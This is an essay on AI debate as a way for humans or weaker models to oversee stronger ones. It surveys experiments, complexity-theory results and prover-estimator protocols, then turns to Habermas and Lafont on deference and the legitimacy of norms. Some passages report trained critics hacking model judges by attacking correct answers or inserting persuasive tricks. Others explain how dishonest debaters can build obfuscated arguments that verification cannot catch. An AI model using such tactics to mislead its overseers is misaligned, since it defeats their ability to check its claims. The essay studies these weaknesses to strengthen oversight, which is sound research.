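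A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose *r*, the chance that an attack on a false answer succeeds, is 95%, and *f*, the chance that an attack on a true one does, is 80%. The judge then rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still wins 20% of the time and a wrong one only 5%, so the solver does four times as well by being right. Training can therefore produce a better solver even when the debates have become a poor way to learn which solutions are right. This suits the DeepMind team, which plans to keep only the solver's first answer after training and doesn't mind if the critic lies during it, but it is much less welcome to someone who hoped that the judge would follow the better argument.

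Several differences between the two experiments may explain why one judge held up and the other didn't:

| | Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Easier, and the model could already solve most of them |
| Handicap on the solver | None | A cap of 768 tokens on its reasoning |
| Length of critique | At most 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or about 550 words |
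| Judge | A smaller model from the same family | A small model from another family, or a copy of the debater |

The difficulty of the problems matters because the critic earns a reward only when the judge rejects a solution. If nine in ten solutions are correct, an honest critic has few chances to earn a reward, and the quickest way to earn more is to attack correct solutions. Harder problems leave more real mistakes to find. The DeepMind researchers emphasise this difference, and think it led Wells and colleagues to handicap their model artificially.

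Critique length is the explanation with the most direct support, since DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge when it had no word limit. Speaking last cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment. Wells and colleagues used a single random seed and call their results preliminary.

The judge's habits may also matter. In the three pairs where the critics tested by Elasky and colleagues helped, the judge checked their claims. It accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Those critics had not been trained to win, but the critic in Wells and colleagues' experiment had been, and it raised *f* instead.

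### What may carry over to people

Some of these tricks would probably fail with a human judge. Few people would accept a solution because it includes a note saying that the judge is convinced. A person who sees the same trick fifty times may catch on, whereas a frozen model would keep accepting it. But in the original proposal, the debaters would mostly train against a model that stands in for human judges, and they could exploit its mistakes, including ones that no person would make. Arnesen and colleagues' judge, fine-tuned on human verdicts, is an early example of such a model. Regularly comparing the model's verdicts with new human ones would catch some exploits, but not those that also fool people.

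Mathematics also gives the judge something definite to check. The DeepMind researchers expect that a model judge would be much worse at telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions without clear answers. There is no obvious reason why people wouldn't have the same difficulty.

It also matters whether judge hacking gets worse because the judge is poor or because the debaters are much better than the judge, since that gap will keep widening as debaters improve much faster than people. In Wang's experiments, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply. In two planned comparisons, the pair with the wider gap between judge and solver succumbed sooner, whereas Wang expected it to succumb later if the gap protected the judge.

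## Whether a judge can settle an argument too large to follow

The judges in the mathematics experiments could read the whole solution. But a superior reasoner's argument might run to thousands of pages, and a human judge could neither read it all nor tell which page to doubt. Debate's designers hoped the debaters would narrow their disagreement until the judge had only one small step to check.

### Eight numbers

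Suppose Alice and Bob can see eight numbers: 3, 8, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6 and 1. The judge has time to look at only one of them. Alice says they add up to 37. The true total is 36, so Bob demands the total of each half. Alice's two figures must add up to 37, or the judge will notice, so at least one of them has to be false. Bob adds up the halves himself to find a false one, then asks Alice to split that half again.

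| Step | Numbers in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's two parts | True parts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight | 37 | 18 and 19 | 18 and 18 | The last four |
| 2 | 7, 4, 6, 1 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | The last two |
| 3 | 6, 1 | 8 | 6 and 2 | 6 and 1 | The last one |

The judge looks at the last number, sees a 1 where Alice said 2, and rules for Bob. The judge has done three additions and read one number. If Alice had started with the true total, she could have given true figures at every step, and the judge would have found her right whichever figure Bob challenged.

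Each step halves the set of numbers in dispute, so a million numbers would take only 20 steps. Irving and colleagues describe the same game for counting the primes below a very large number. Alice states the count for the whole range and for half of it, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract counts and test whether that number is prime. If the range contains 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the game takes 100 steps. But Bob needs the true count for each half to know which one Alice has miscounted.

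### What a limited judge can decide

Complexity theory makes this hope precise by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that such a judge can check. Whether a large sudoku has a solution is an NP question, because the judge can check a completed grid. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of moves is limited. A full winning strategy must cover every possible reply, so it is usually far too long to check. But two perfect players can settle the question with a single game, which even a novice can score.

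Irving and colleagues showed that with optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can decide any PSPACE question by debate, but only NP questions by judging answers directly. The reason lies in a formula. If *H* is the judge and *q* the question, Alice can win when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … *H*(*q*, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes

In words, Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on until the judge agrees with her. A formula with only the opening statement describes an NP question. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such formulas can describe every question in PSPACE.

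Every NP question is also in PSPACE, since a computer can try each possible proof in turn and reuse the same memory. Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains anything more. If the two classes are the same, a second debater does not widen the range of questions a judge can decide in principle.

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". Their judge follows a fixed rule without making mistakes, and their debaters have unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude that a person could supervise models able to solve PSPACE problems, but argues that research should centre on learning instead. The theorem shows that a winning strategy exists for the true answer, but not that training will find it.

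### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read. A bit is a single 0 or 1. In their method, Alice writes out a whole computation as a series of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Bob names a gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit. If the computation has *s* gates, she reads at most

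log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. This comes to about 23 for a million gates and 43 for a million million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 bits for a question that is a million bits long. They proved that for every question debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

A judge can't do much better than this. She uses each bit she reads to decide where to look next, so with *k* readings she can reach fewer than 2^*k* different places. If any of a million bits could change the answer, she needs about 20 readings to be able to reach them all.

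The judge uses nearly all of the 23 bits to find where to look, and only three to settle the dispute. Her work is this small only because Bob always knows where to send her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and leave open whether the result holds when that power is limited or when the debaters are real language models.

### When the true answer wins

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey studied a simpler game in which debaters can only reveal facts and cannot lie about them. Each debater gives an answer, then they take turns revealing one fact at a time, up to *N* each. The judge updates her beliefs correctly on each fact but doesn't account for the debaters having chosen which ones to show. The debater whose answer is closer to her final belief wins.

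If the answer depends on no more than *N* facts, the honest debater wins, because either debater can reveal all of them. With one more relevant fact, the judge can end up as wrong as possible. Some failures occur because the question is unfair to one side. Suppose an aircraft is safe only if all ten of its parts are sound, and the judge starts out thinking that each part is as likely to be faulty as sound. All ten are sound, but each debater may reveal only five facts. The honest debater reveals five sound parts, and the other reveals only irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the seats. The judge now thinks the chance that all ten parts are sound is (½)⁵, or about 3%, and wrongly sides with the dishonest debater.

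The honest debater would do better if it could claim that all ten parts were sound and challenge its opponent to name a faulty one. The judge could then settle the argument by inspecting only the part the opponent named. Kovařík and Carey leave such general claims out of their model, though they think the claims are probably critical to debate's success.

Debate works much better in their model when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like different people's answers to a questionnaire. Each debater shows its strongest evidence, and the judge adds up the weights on both sides. Her error then depends only on the difference in total weight between the evidence each side has not shown. If that evidence is weak, or about equally strong on both sides, she gets close to the truth without seeing everything.

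The model also gives a reason to run debates in both orders. If reversing the order moves the judge's belief from 40% to 80%, at least one of those beliefs must be off by 20 points or more. A large order effect is therefore a warning that the debate is not leading the judge to the truth, even when nobody knows the answer.

### An error that neither debater can find

Bob could point to the false half-total because he could add up the numbers. Suppose instead that somebody tells him the true total but he cannot see the numbers. He knows that 37 is wrong, but he has to guess which half contains the mistake, and then guess twice more, so he reaches the false number one time in eight. With a million numbers he would reach it about one time in a million, and the judge would almost always find that the number she checked matched what Alice had said.

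Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, reported this problem after testing debate with human debaters and judges. They called it an obfuscated argument, meaning a long argument that both debaters know contains an error neither can feasibly locate. Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. One debater, Alice, claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false. To say which, the other debater, Bob, would have to narrow down where the factors lie. If he could do that reliably, he could find the factors, a problem so hard that widely used encryption relies on its difficulty.

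Bob can't win by insisting that Alice's argument contains an error somewhere, because Alice can say the same about his. He relies on a proof that the quick test works, and she can reply that some step in the proof must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. Any step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be right, and so will almost any step the judge checks in Alice's argument. To tell the two apart, the judge would have to check a large share of the steps, which is the work debate was supposed to save her.

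Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, since Bob could explain why a factor is much harder to find than a mistake in a short proof. They were more worried about the physics questions they had been studying, on topics such as icebergs and a ball on a string. For every one of these questions, they thought a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that nobody could distinguish from an honest one.

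In their recipe, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about as likely true as false if its answer is wrong. It asserts the claim, argues that the claim supports its answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such claims will include at least one false claim more than 99.9% of the time. The debater can use false claims to defend its answer without knowing which ones are false.

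Honest arguments don't look much better to the judge. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments and reached about 30 claims in each before the halfway point. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the final claims.

Part of the trouble is that experts can't always spell out how they know something. A specialist who has seen hundreds of similar patients may be right to be 90% sure of a diagnosis, yet unable to write down an argument whose every step her patient could check. If her opponent builds a long case from steps her experience doesn't cover, she may be sure it is wrong and still not find the mistake. Habermas thought a hearer needs access to the speaker's reasons, but this specialist is relying on judgment trained by experience, which she can't share with the hearer.

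None of this contradicts the PSPACE theorem, since a debater with unlimited computing power could find the factors. It does mean the theorem proves little about debaters with limited power.

### Writing out every step

One way to prevent obfuscation, described in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to make Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to a step that he disputes, and the judge checks it. Bob can go through the steps one by one, so he needs little more computing power than it took to produce the argument, even if Alice has far more. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X*, Alice would have to write out each division, and there are far too many.

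Large arguments burden honest debaters as well. An AI system that has written a large program would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. If each claim rests on 99 others, an argument three levels deep contains 970,299 basic steps. A system that relies on something like a specialist's trained eye might have no human-readable argument of manageable length.

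Two further results raise the question of whether the judge needs Bob. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), a debate whose honest opponent is efficient can be replaced by a single speaker's argument with the same guarantees. Roughly, if an efficient procedure can do Bob's job, the judge's side can run that procedure itself. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-speaker protocols.

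This casts some doubt on the idea that a second reasoner restores a discourse of equals. It suggests that the judge needs a reliable way to find errors and that a rival speaker is only one way to get it. But nobody has a program that reliably finds the errors in a superior reasoner's argument, and developers want a second debater because they hope competition will produce such a program.

### Estimating instead of locating

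Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the debaters go back to exploring only a small part of the argument, but no longer require Bob to find the error. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice divides her claim into a few subclaims.
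3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim, until they reach one that a human can judge.

Alice earns points for the errors she finds in Bob's estimates. The bigger the error, the more she earns, but only if she was right about its direction. An error is an inconsistency between Bob's estimates until the last round, when it is a difference between his estimate and the human's judgment. Alice starts with some points if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

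Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true and that the main claim is false. These estimates are consistent because he is sure that one of the ten is false. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the next error in the same way, he is off by about one point. Alice now loses when neither debater can find the error, whereas Bob lost in the narrowing game.

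The drawback is that Bob can also cast doubt on sound arguments. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose that no subclaim has a probability of more than ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, however the errors are related,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

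Suppose 66 of 99 studies found that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of the studies did. Her claim would fail only if at least 17 of the 66 were wrong. If 17 were wrong but nobody knew which, each would have a 17/66, or 26%, chance of being wrong, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 studies had favoured the drug, a single mistake would overturn the claim, and ρ would be 50.

A proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 1,000. Alice could instead halve the proof repeatedly, which lowers ρ to 2 at each level, but she would need about ten levels, and 2¹⁰ is again about 1,000.

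Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice even when her argument is unstable, using about as much computation as she does if there are few subclaims. However, if the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, an honest Alice loses. They accept this because the protocol cannot tell true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. They also think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. The original theorem contained an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers found the error, joined as authors, and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

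### How many human judgments it takes

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen then simplified the protocol. In Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice again divides her claim into subclaims. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from there. He doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true.

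If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies favour the drug when most of the 99 don't, she must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of hitting a lie. If the argument has three levels like this, his chance of reaching a false basic step is at least one in 4³, or 64. To be 99% sure of catching a lie, the judge would have to hold just under 300 such debates, each ending in one human judgment. This is far fewer than the 970,299 steps in the full argument, but far more than the single check in the narrowing game, where Bob always knew which claim to challenge.

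Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions. In general, the number of judgments has to grow as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. Their protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate by making honesty each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The earlier guarantee held only on average and required Bob to adapt to Alice's particular strategy.

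All this assumes that the human's answer at the bottom is correct by definition. If a person wrongly rejected one true step in 100, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 300 debates about 95% of the time. Irving points out that systematic human bias can break the guarantee even if the protocol itself is sound.

In the only end-to-end training test of prover-estimator debate so far, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), two copies of a small Llama model were trained on the QuALITY stories, with stronger models standing in for the human at the end. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and not just the models' size. But their models had only a billion parameters, the prover was updated at most 20 times, and the estimator sometimes failed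 to state a valid probability even before training. The result shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee successful training, but it is weak evidence about what stronger models would learn.

### The safety case and correlated evidence

The 2025 safety case from the UK AI Security Institute shows how much a developer would need besides a good protocol. For debate training to reward the right behaviour, Buhl and colleagues assume:

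- exploration guarantees, so that the debaters cannot get stuck in weak play or avoid better strategies on purpose;
- a solution to obfuscated arguments;
- good human input, because human judgments settle the final steps.

For the trained system then to behave well enough in use, they also assume:

- online training, which continues while people are using the system;
- a low-stakes setting, where no single mistake would be disastrous.

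Prover-estimator debate and its successor address the second assumption, but only for claims that have a stable argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of safety case more generally. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify a system after building it.

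Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), three of whom had co-written the safety case, warn in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that debate may also fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. They are concerned with AI systems that do safety research and then estimate whether the next system is safe.

Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If all five depend on the same assumption and fail together whenever it is false, the chance is one in ten. A judge who treats these dependent tests as independent underestimates this chance by a factor of 10,000. Bob cannot expose the mistake by pointing to a false test result, because every report is accurate.

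He could still dispute that the tests are independent. But the judge would then have to decide how strongly the tests are related, and that question may not break down into smaller ones she can check. Bowkis and colleagues expect such correlations to be common, since copies of one model share their training, and researchers share assumptions and biases. The protocols of Li and colleagues and of Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from an agreed rule for combining the subclaims, such as a majority vote. When the evidence is correlated, choosing the right rule may be the hardest part of the question. Kovařík and Carey's most favourable results also depended on independent evidence.

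### Following an argument or trusting a procedure

In the dispute about eight numbers, the judge sees for herself that the last number is 1, so she doesn't have to rely on either debater's reputation or manner. But that one number doesn't prove her verdict that the total is not 37. She hasn't seen the other seven, and the total could still be 37 if Alice had also made one of them too small. Her verdict therefore also depends on an inference about Alice, who could have given correct figures at every step if her total had been right.

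When Alice wins, the judge depends on the debaters even more. The judge has checked only one number, and she accepts the rest because Bob wanted to win, knew how to add and still found nothing wrong. Similarly, a patient might accept an operation because a second specialist, who had every reason to object, raised only an objection that failed. This is a good reason as long as the second specialist could have found a real mistake. If Alice's argument is obfuscated, Bob can't find the mistake, and the judge may be unable to tell this from what she reads.

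A defender of debate can answer that the judge understands why the procedure works. The argument for narrowing the dispute takes only a few sentences, and she can test it on sums she has added up herself. Her trust is therefore better founded than trust in a surgeon's reputation, and Habermas came to accept a similar reliance on procedure in courts. But the argument assumes that Bob can find the errors, and the judge cannot test that assumption on the questions where she most needs help.

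The later protocols assume less about Bob, but they give the judge less of an argument to follow. When Bob shows that Alice's case is too sensitive, Alice loses, and the judge doesn't learn whether her claim was true. Alice may have had a valid proof, but the judge rejects it because she could not have told it from a bad one.

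## Whether a correct verdict is enough

A judge may pick the right answer without understanding why it is right, and the people affected by the decision may still have good reason to reject it.

Suppose a virus is spreading, and a health authority is considering a rule that would bar visitors from care homes for eight weeks. Two AI systems argue before one official about whether the rule would reduce deaths among residents. She correctly concludes that it would.

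Suppose an official judges a debate and correctly decides that keeping visitors out of care homes saves lives. She may have decided this because the winning side cited more studies, while the real reason the rule works is that the homes test their staff every day but let visitors in untested. An official who understood this would see that testing visitors at the door might save as many lives, but one who knows only that the rule works can't tell. Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, and the result was inconclusive.

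A 91-year-old resident may understand the argument and agree that the rule would save lives. She may still object that she would rather risk infection than spend eight of her remaining weeks without seeing her husband. Her objection contradicts nothing in the debate. Whether the authority should adopt the rule depends partly on how much a visit is worth compared with the risk, which the debaters never argued about.

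Acceptance doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. Every resident and relative might accept a rule because they all wrongly believe that it works.

### Checking a claim without seeing how the AI reached it

A judge who can't follow a whole argument may still have a better basis for a verdict than trust. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, set out conditions for what they call verifiability without transparency. A claim is verifiable in this sense if a person can decide whether to accept it by checking its consequences, or parts of an argument for it, without seeing inside the AI system or reconstructing how it reached the claim. Asking the system to explain itself is a poor substitute for these checks, because the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer.

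Their set-up has only one AI system, as in a consultancy, but the person accepts a claim only on the strength of checks she carries out herself. In their main example, the system has drawn up a conference schedule and says that it contains no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that must hold for this to be true, such as that Lee's keynote doesn't overlap with Lee's panel. She then picks requirements at random and compares each with the original records. If there are *J* requirements and at least one fails, each check exposes a conflict with a probability of at least 1/*J*, whatever the system says. The chance that a faulty schedule survives *n* checks is at most

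(1 − 1/*J*)^*n*

With 20 requirements, she would need 59 random checks to bring this below 5%, so it would be better to check each requirement once. Random checks save work only when each one is likely to reveal an error.

Multiplying two large tables of numbers is an example. A person can check a claimed result without repeating the calculation by multiplying both the original tables and the claimed result by a random column of 0s and 1s, which is much less work. If the result is wrong, the two answers will differ at least half the time, so a wrong result passes five such checks at most one time in 32.

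People also make mistakes when they check. If a correctly performed check lets a false claim pass with probability *q*, and the person performs it correctly with a probability of at least *c*, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Using assumed error rates, Zhang and colleagues compared five of these quick checks with one full multiplication. The five checks would accept a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. For the full multiplication, the figures were 6.2% and 93.8%. Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

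After five checks, the person has good reason to believe the result but still doesn't know how the system calculated it. A debate can give the judge similar assurance, with the opponent choosing the step to check.

There is no complete list of requirements for checking the claim that a visiting rule would save lives, and no quick test that would catch a mistake in it even half the time. Without a guarantee of that kind, checking may achieve little. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a small model, Haiku 4.5, took the person's place and chose its own challenges. On graduate-level science questions, it accepted 67% of a stronger model's right answers without any revision, and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

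Their theory also covers only statements that are definitely true or false, so it doesn't apply to every question about what an authority should do. Holland and colleagues point out that even when the verdict is correct, truthful debaters can steer a judge by choosing what to present.

### Norms and the people they affect

Habermas held norms, or rules about what people should do, to a standard that doesn't apply to factual claims. Under his discourse principle (D), a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it as a participant in a discourse about it. A further principle, (U), specifies that they would have to accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects for each person's interests and values if everybody followed the norm.

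Scientists' agreement that visitors spread the virus is evidence for the claim, but it doesn't make the claim true. Habermas thought norms were different, because agreement among everyone affected, if reached for good reasons, helps to make a norm valid. A bargain wouldn't count, because families who dropped their objections in return for a payment would be accepting the rule for their own advantage, not because they thought it justified.

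Kant assumed that each person could test a norm alone, by imagining themselves in everyone else's situation. Habermas objected that this works only if people's lives and interests are much the same. A 45-year-old official may wrongly think she knows what eight weeks without visitors would mean to someone who is 91.

(D) requires only that everyone *could* agree, so one person may form a view about a norm before the others have agreed. Habermas said only that she then carries a heavier burden of justification. Her verdict amounts to a prediction of what the others would accept after a proper discussion, and they may prove it wrong. Two AI debaters could point out interests she had overlooked, but they would also be guessing unless somebody asked the residents.

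In *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts*, Habermas (2020) accepted that minorities may have to submit for a time to majority decisions, provided that these come out of public argument and remain open to challenge. The visiting rule therefore doesn't need every resident's consent. But he insisted that a dispute over a norm, unlike one over a fact, cannot be separated from whether the people involved convince one another. An expert can find out whether the rule saves lives without convincing anyone, but on Habermas's view nobody can establish in the same way that the rule is right for everyone involved.

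### Lafont on blind deference

Unlike Habermas, the philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that agreement in discourse indicates that a norm is right but doesn't make it right. On her view, a judge could be right about a norm that nobody else had yet accepted. But she argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens who are expected to defer blindly to somebody else's decisions no longer govern themselves, however good the decisions are.

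Lafont (2020) explains in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to critics of her book, that a person defers blindly when she has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would have made herself after thinking it over with the relevant information. Someone who chooses a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, for example. But a voter who knows almost nothing about pensions is not deferring blindly if she picks a party because it shares her values and will probably decide as she would have.

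The political theorist Robert Goodin challenged this account with two imaginary citizens who both accept whatever the majority decides. The first has read a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives her what she wants more often than any other rule would. The second believes majorities are the most likely to be correct. Goodin thinks neither defers blindly, because both used their own judgement in deciding to defer. Lafont agrees about the first citizen but thinks the second does defer blindly, since a correct decision might go against everything that citizen values. Someone who accepts the verdict of an AI debate because debates are usually reliable is in much the same position as the second citizen.

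Goodin replies that some people may value correctness above everything else. Lafont answers that "you may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own." To make a decision their own, people have to fit it in with their other beliefs, which requires knowing why it is right. Suppose a majority votes to permit gene editing of human embryos. Editing might be acceptable because it is harmless, because its benefits outweigh its risks, or because utilitarianism is true, and each reason has different implications for other questions. A citizen who knows only that the majority is probably right can't tell which of her other beliefs she needs to change.

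Taken alone, this argument would also apply to a person who takes a medicine because a regulator has approved it. She can't say what follows for other medicines either, but few people would think she had lost control of her life. Lafont thinks politics is different because it involves coercion. Citizens who impose a rule on others with an equal right to make the rules owe them reasons, even if they are sure the others are wrong. In science, by contrast, she thinks it can be useful to ignore views that have long been disproved.

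Her argument therefore leaves room for debates about facts. Lafont (2020), in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors and economists could explain the choices a society faced but had no special right to make them. AI debaters could also explain such choices. She adds that citizens can't leave the choice of means entirely to experts, because an effective means may violate somebody's rights. Barring visitors is one such means.

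### One judge or a small panel

The 91-year-old resident has no particular reason to think that an official she has never met weighs risk and company the way she does. Adding more judges can correct independent errors about a fact, but it doesn't solve this problem.

Lafont makes the point about minipublics, groups of randomly selected citizens who study an issue, discuss it and recommend a policy. She argues that unless the group is unanimous, an outsider has no more reason to think she shares the majority's values than the minority's. This seems too strong. If 80 out of 100 randomly chosen people favoured a rule after studying it, a citizen who had no idea which side she would take could reasonably guess that she would have been among the 80. But most people know something about their own values, and a resident who treasures her husband's visits has good reason to think she would have been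 among the 20.

A panel of three tells her even less. If half the public would reject a rule on reflection, three people chosen at random would still all support it one time in eight.

Lafont also worries about uninvolved citizens simply following such a group. If 65% of voters would have backed its recommendation anyway, and voters who trust the group raise the figure to 80%, opponents seem to face a much broader consensus than exists. She would rather people treated the recommendation as a reason to look at the arguments. An official could treat an AI debate's verdict the same way, by publishing the debate and inviting objections before adopting the rule.

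People seem to care who sits on citizens' assemblies. In a study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien that Lafont discusses, people were more willing to accept an assembly's decision if they saw its members as like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for whether people liked the decision. They also wanted the assembly to include members from the opposing camp. Lafont replies that whether people think a decision is legitimate can't settle whether it is.

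### When deference can be justified

The political theorist Sebastián Linares (2023) objects in *Democracia sin atajos* that Lafont's ideal is too cognitively demanding for ordinary citizens, and that she overlooks the merits of deferring to people who know more or of suspending judgement.

The way courts work and use expert witnesses supports his side. A conviction can be legitimate even if the defendant rejects it, and a jury may rely on a pathologist whose tests it couldn't repeat. People accept this because the procedure is fairly reliable and the losing side can contest the evidence and appeal. If AI debates usually led to correct verdicts, and anyone affected could reopen them, residents would have a similar reason to accept a verdict without following the argument.

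The evidence on judges' reliability is mixed. Human judges did well in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which supplied verified quotations, but laypeople who judged debates about unfamiliar science were not right often enough to give anyone a good reason to defer to them. Neither result shows how often judges would be right about questions that no human can check, whereas a pathologist's record at least comes from the kind of case the jury is deciding.

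The value of an appeal depends on who can spot the mistake. A resident who knows that her home already tests its visitors can demand a new debate that accounts for this. She can't contest an error in a statistical model unless a capable system does it for her, and then she is relying on the debaters again. She needs no help judging what a visit is worth to her, because she knows more about that than either debater. The argument for deference is therefore much stronger on questions of fact than on questions of value.

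In practice, questions of fact and questions of value are hard to separate. Whoever asked the AI systems whether the rule would reduce deaths had already chosen to count deaths, rather than loneliness or how many good months residents have left. Both debaters could argue flawlessly without questioning that choice.

Lafont doesn't object to contestable procedures as such. She defends judicial review, in which courts can test laws against a constitution, because it lets a minority that the majority has ignored force its objections into public discussion. But she doesn't think a right to withdraw consent is enough. She argues that citizens who hand all political decisions to a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can change their minds later. By this standard, an appeal against the visiting rule should make the authority answer the residents' objections in public, and another verdict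 from a second judge would not be an adequate response.

Lafont's account is less helpful on disputed facts. In *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, Herzog challenged her on the role of experts. In her reply, Lafont asks how lay citizens can choose between experts who disagree, and says she can't answer the question fully. She suggests that political parties could explain expert knowledge in plain terms, since they have the staff and a motive to do it, but she doubts that parties in their present state can do it well enough. AI debate is an attempt to solve this problem. A citizen could consistently accept its help in finding out what the visiting rule would do and still refuse to let it decide whether to have the rule.

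### Debates about values

The experiments with human judges provide almost no evidence about how debate affects judgments about norms. Researchers used questions with known answers so they could count how often the judges were right. Even the disputed claims about COVID-19 that Rahman and colleagues used were factual. A judge who can tell whether cloth masks block aerosols may be no better than anyone else at deciding who should be required to wear one.

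Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran the debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion described earlier. They could not measure accuracy because the questions had no agreed answers. The model that judged the debates gave somewhat steadier verdicts than it did with a lone consultant, but this doesn't show that the verdicts were better. When the debaters took turns, it also favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models.

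Carro and colleagues also had trouble recreating the situation debate is meant for, in which the debaters have an advantage over the judge. When the question is whether to keep a promise or obey the law, there is no obvious text to hide from the judge. The researchers instead used debaters that were more capable than the judge in general, and acknowledged that the gap was small. It isn't clear what a large gap would consist of. A system might know far more about the consequences of a choice, or notice inconsistencies faster, without having any better claim to say how much those consequences matter.

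Other studies have models discuss moral questions among themselves, with no separate judge. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), most discussions of everyday dilemmas ended in consensus, but often because models stuck to their first answer or conformed to the others. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), several copies of a model were asked to agree on moral scenarios, and they shifted towards utilitarian answers, which favour the greatest overall benefit even at some people's expense. Whether this shift is progress or bias depends on one's view of utilitarianism. Neither result shows that people would respond to such discussions in the same way.

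The closest thing to human evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, the system that drafts group statements on political questions. Its designers asked the participants themselves whether they endorsed a statement, which is closer to what (D) requires than checking verdicts against an answer key. Researchers could test debates about values similarly. They could have people who would have to live under a rule read a debate about it. They could then ask those who opposed the rule whether they could accept the reasons for it, and ask everyone to explain the other side's case. To find out whether any agreement rested on the reasons, they could show the same people the strongest objections that the debaters had left out and check whether they still agreed.
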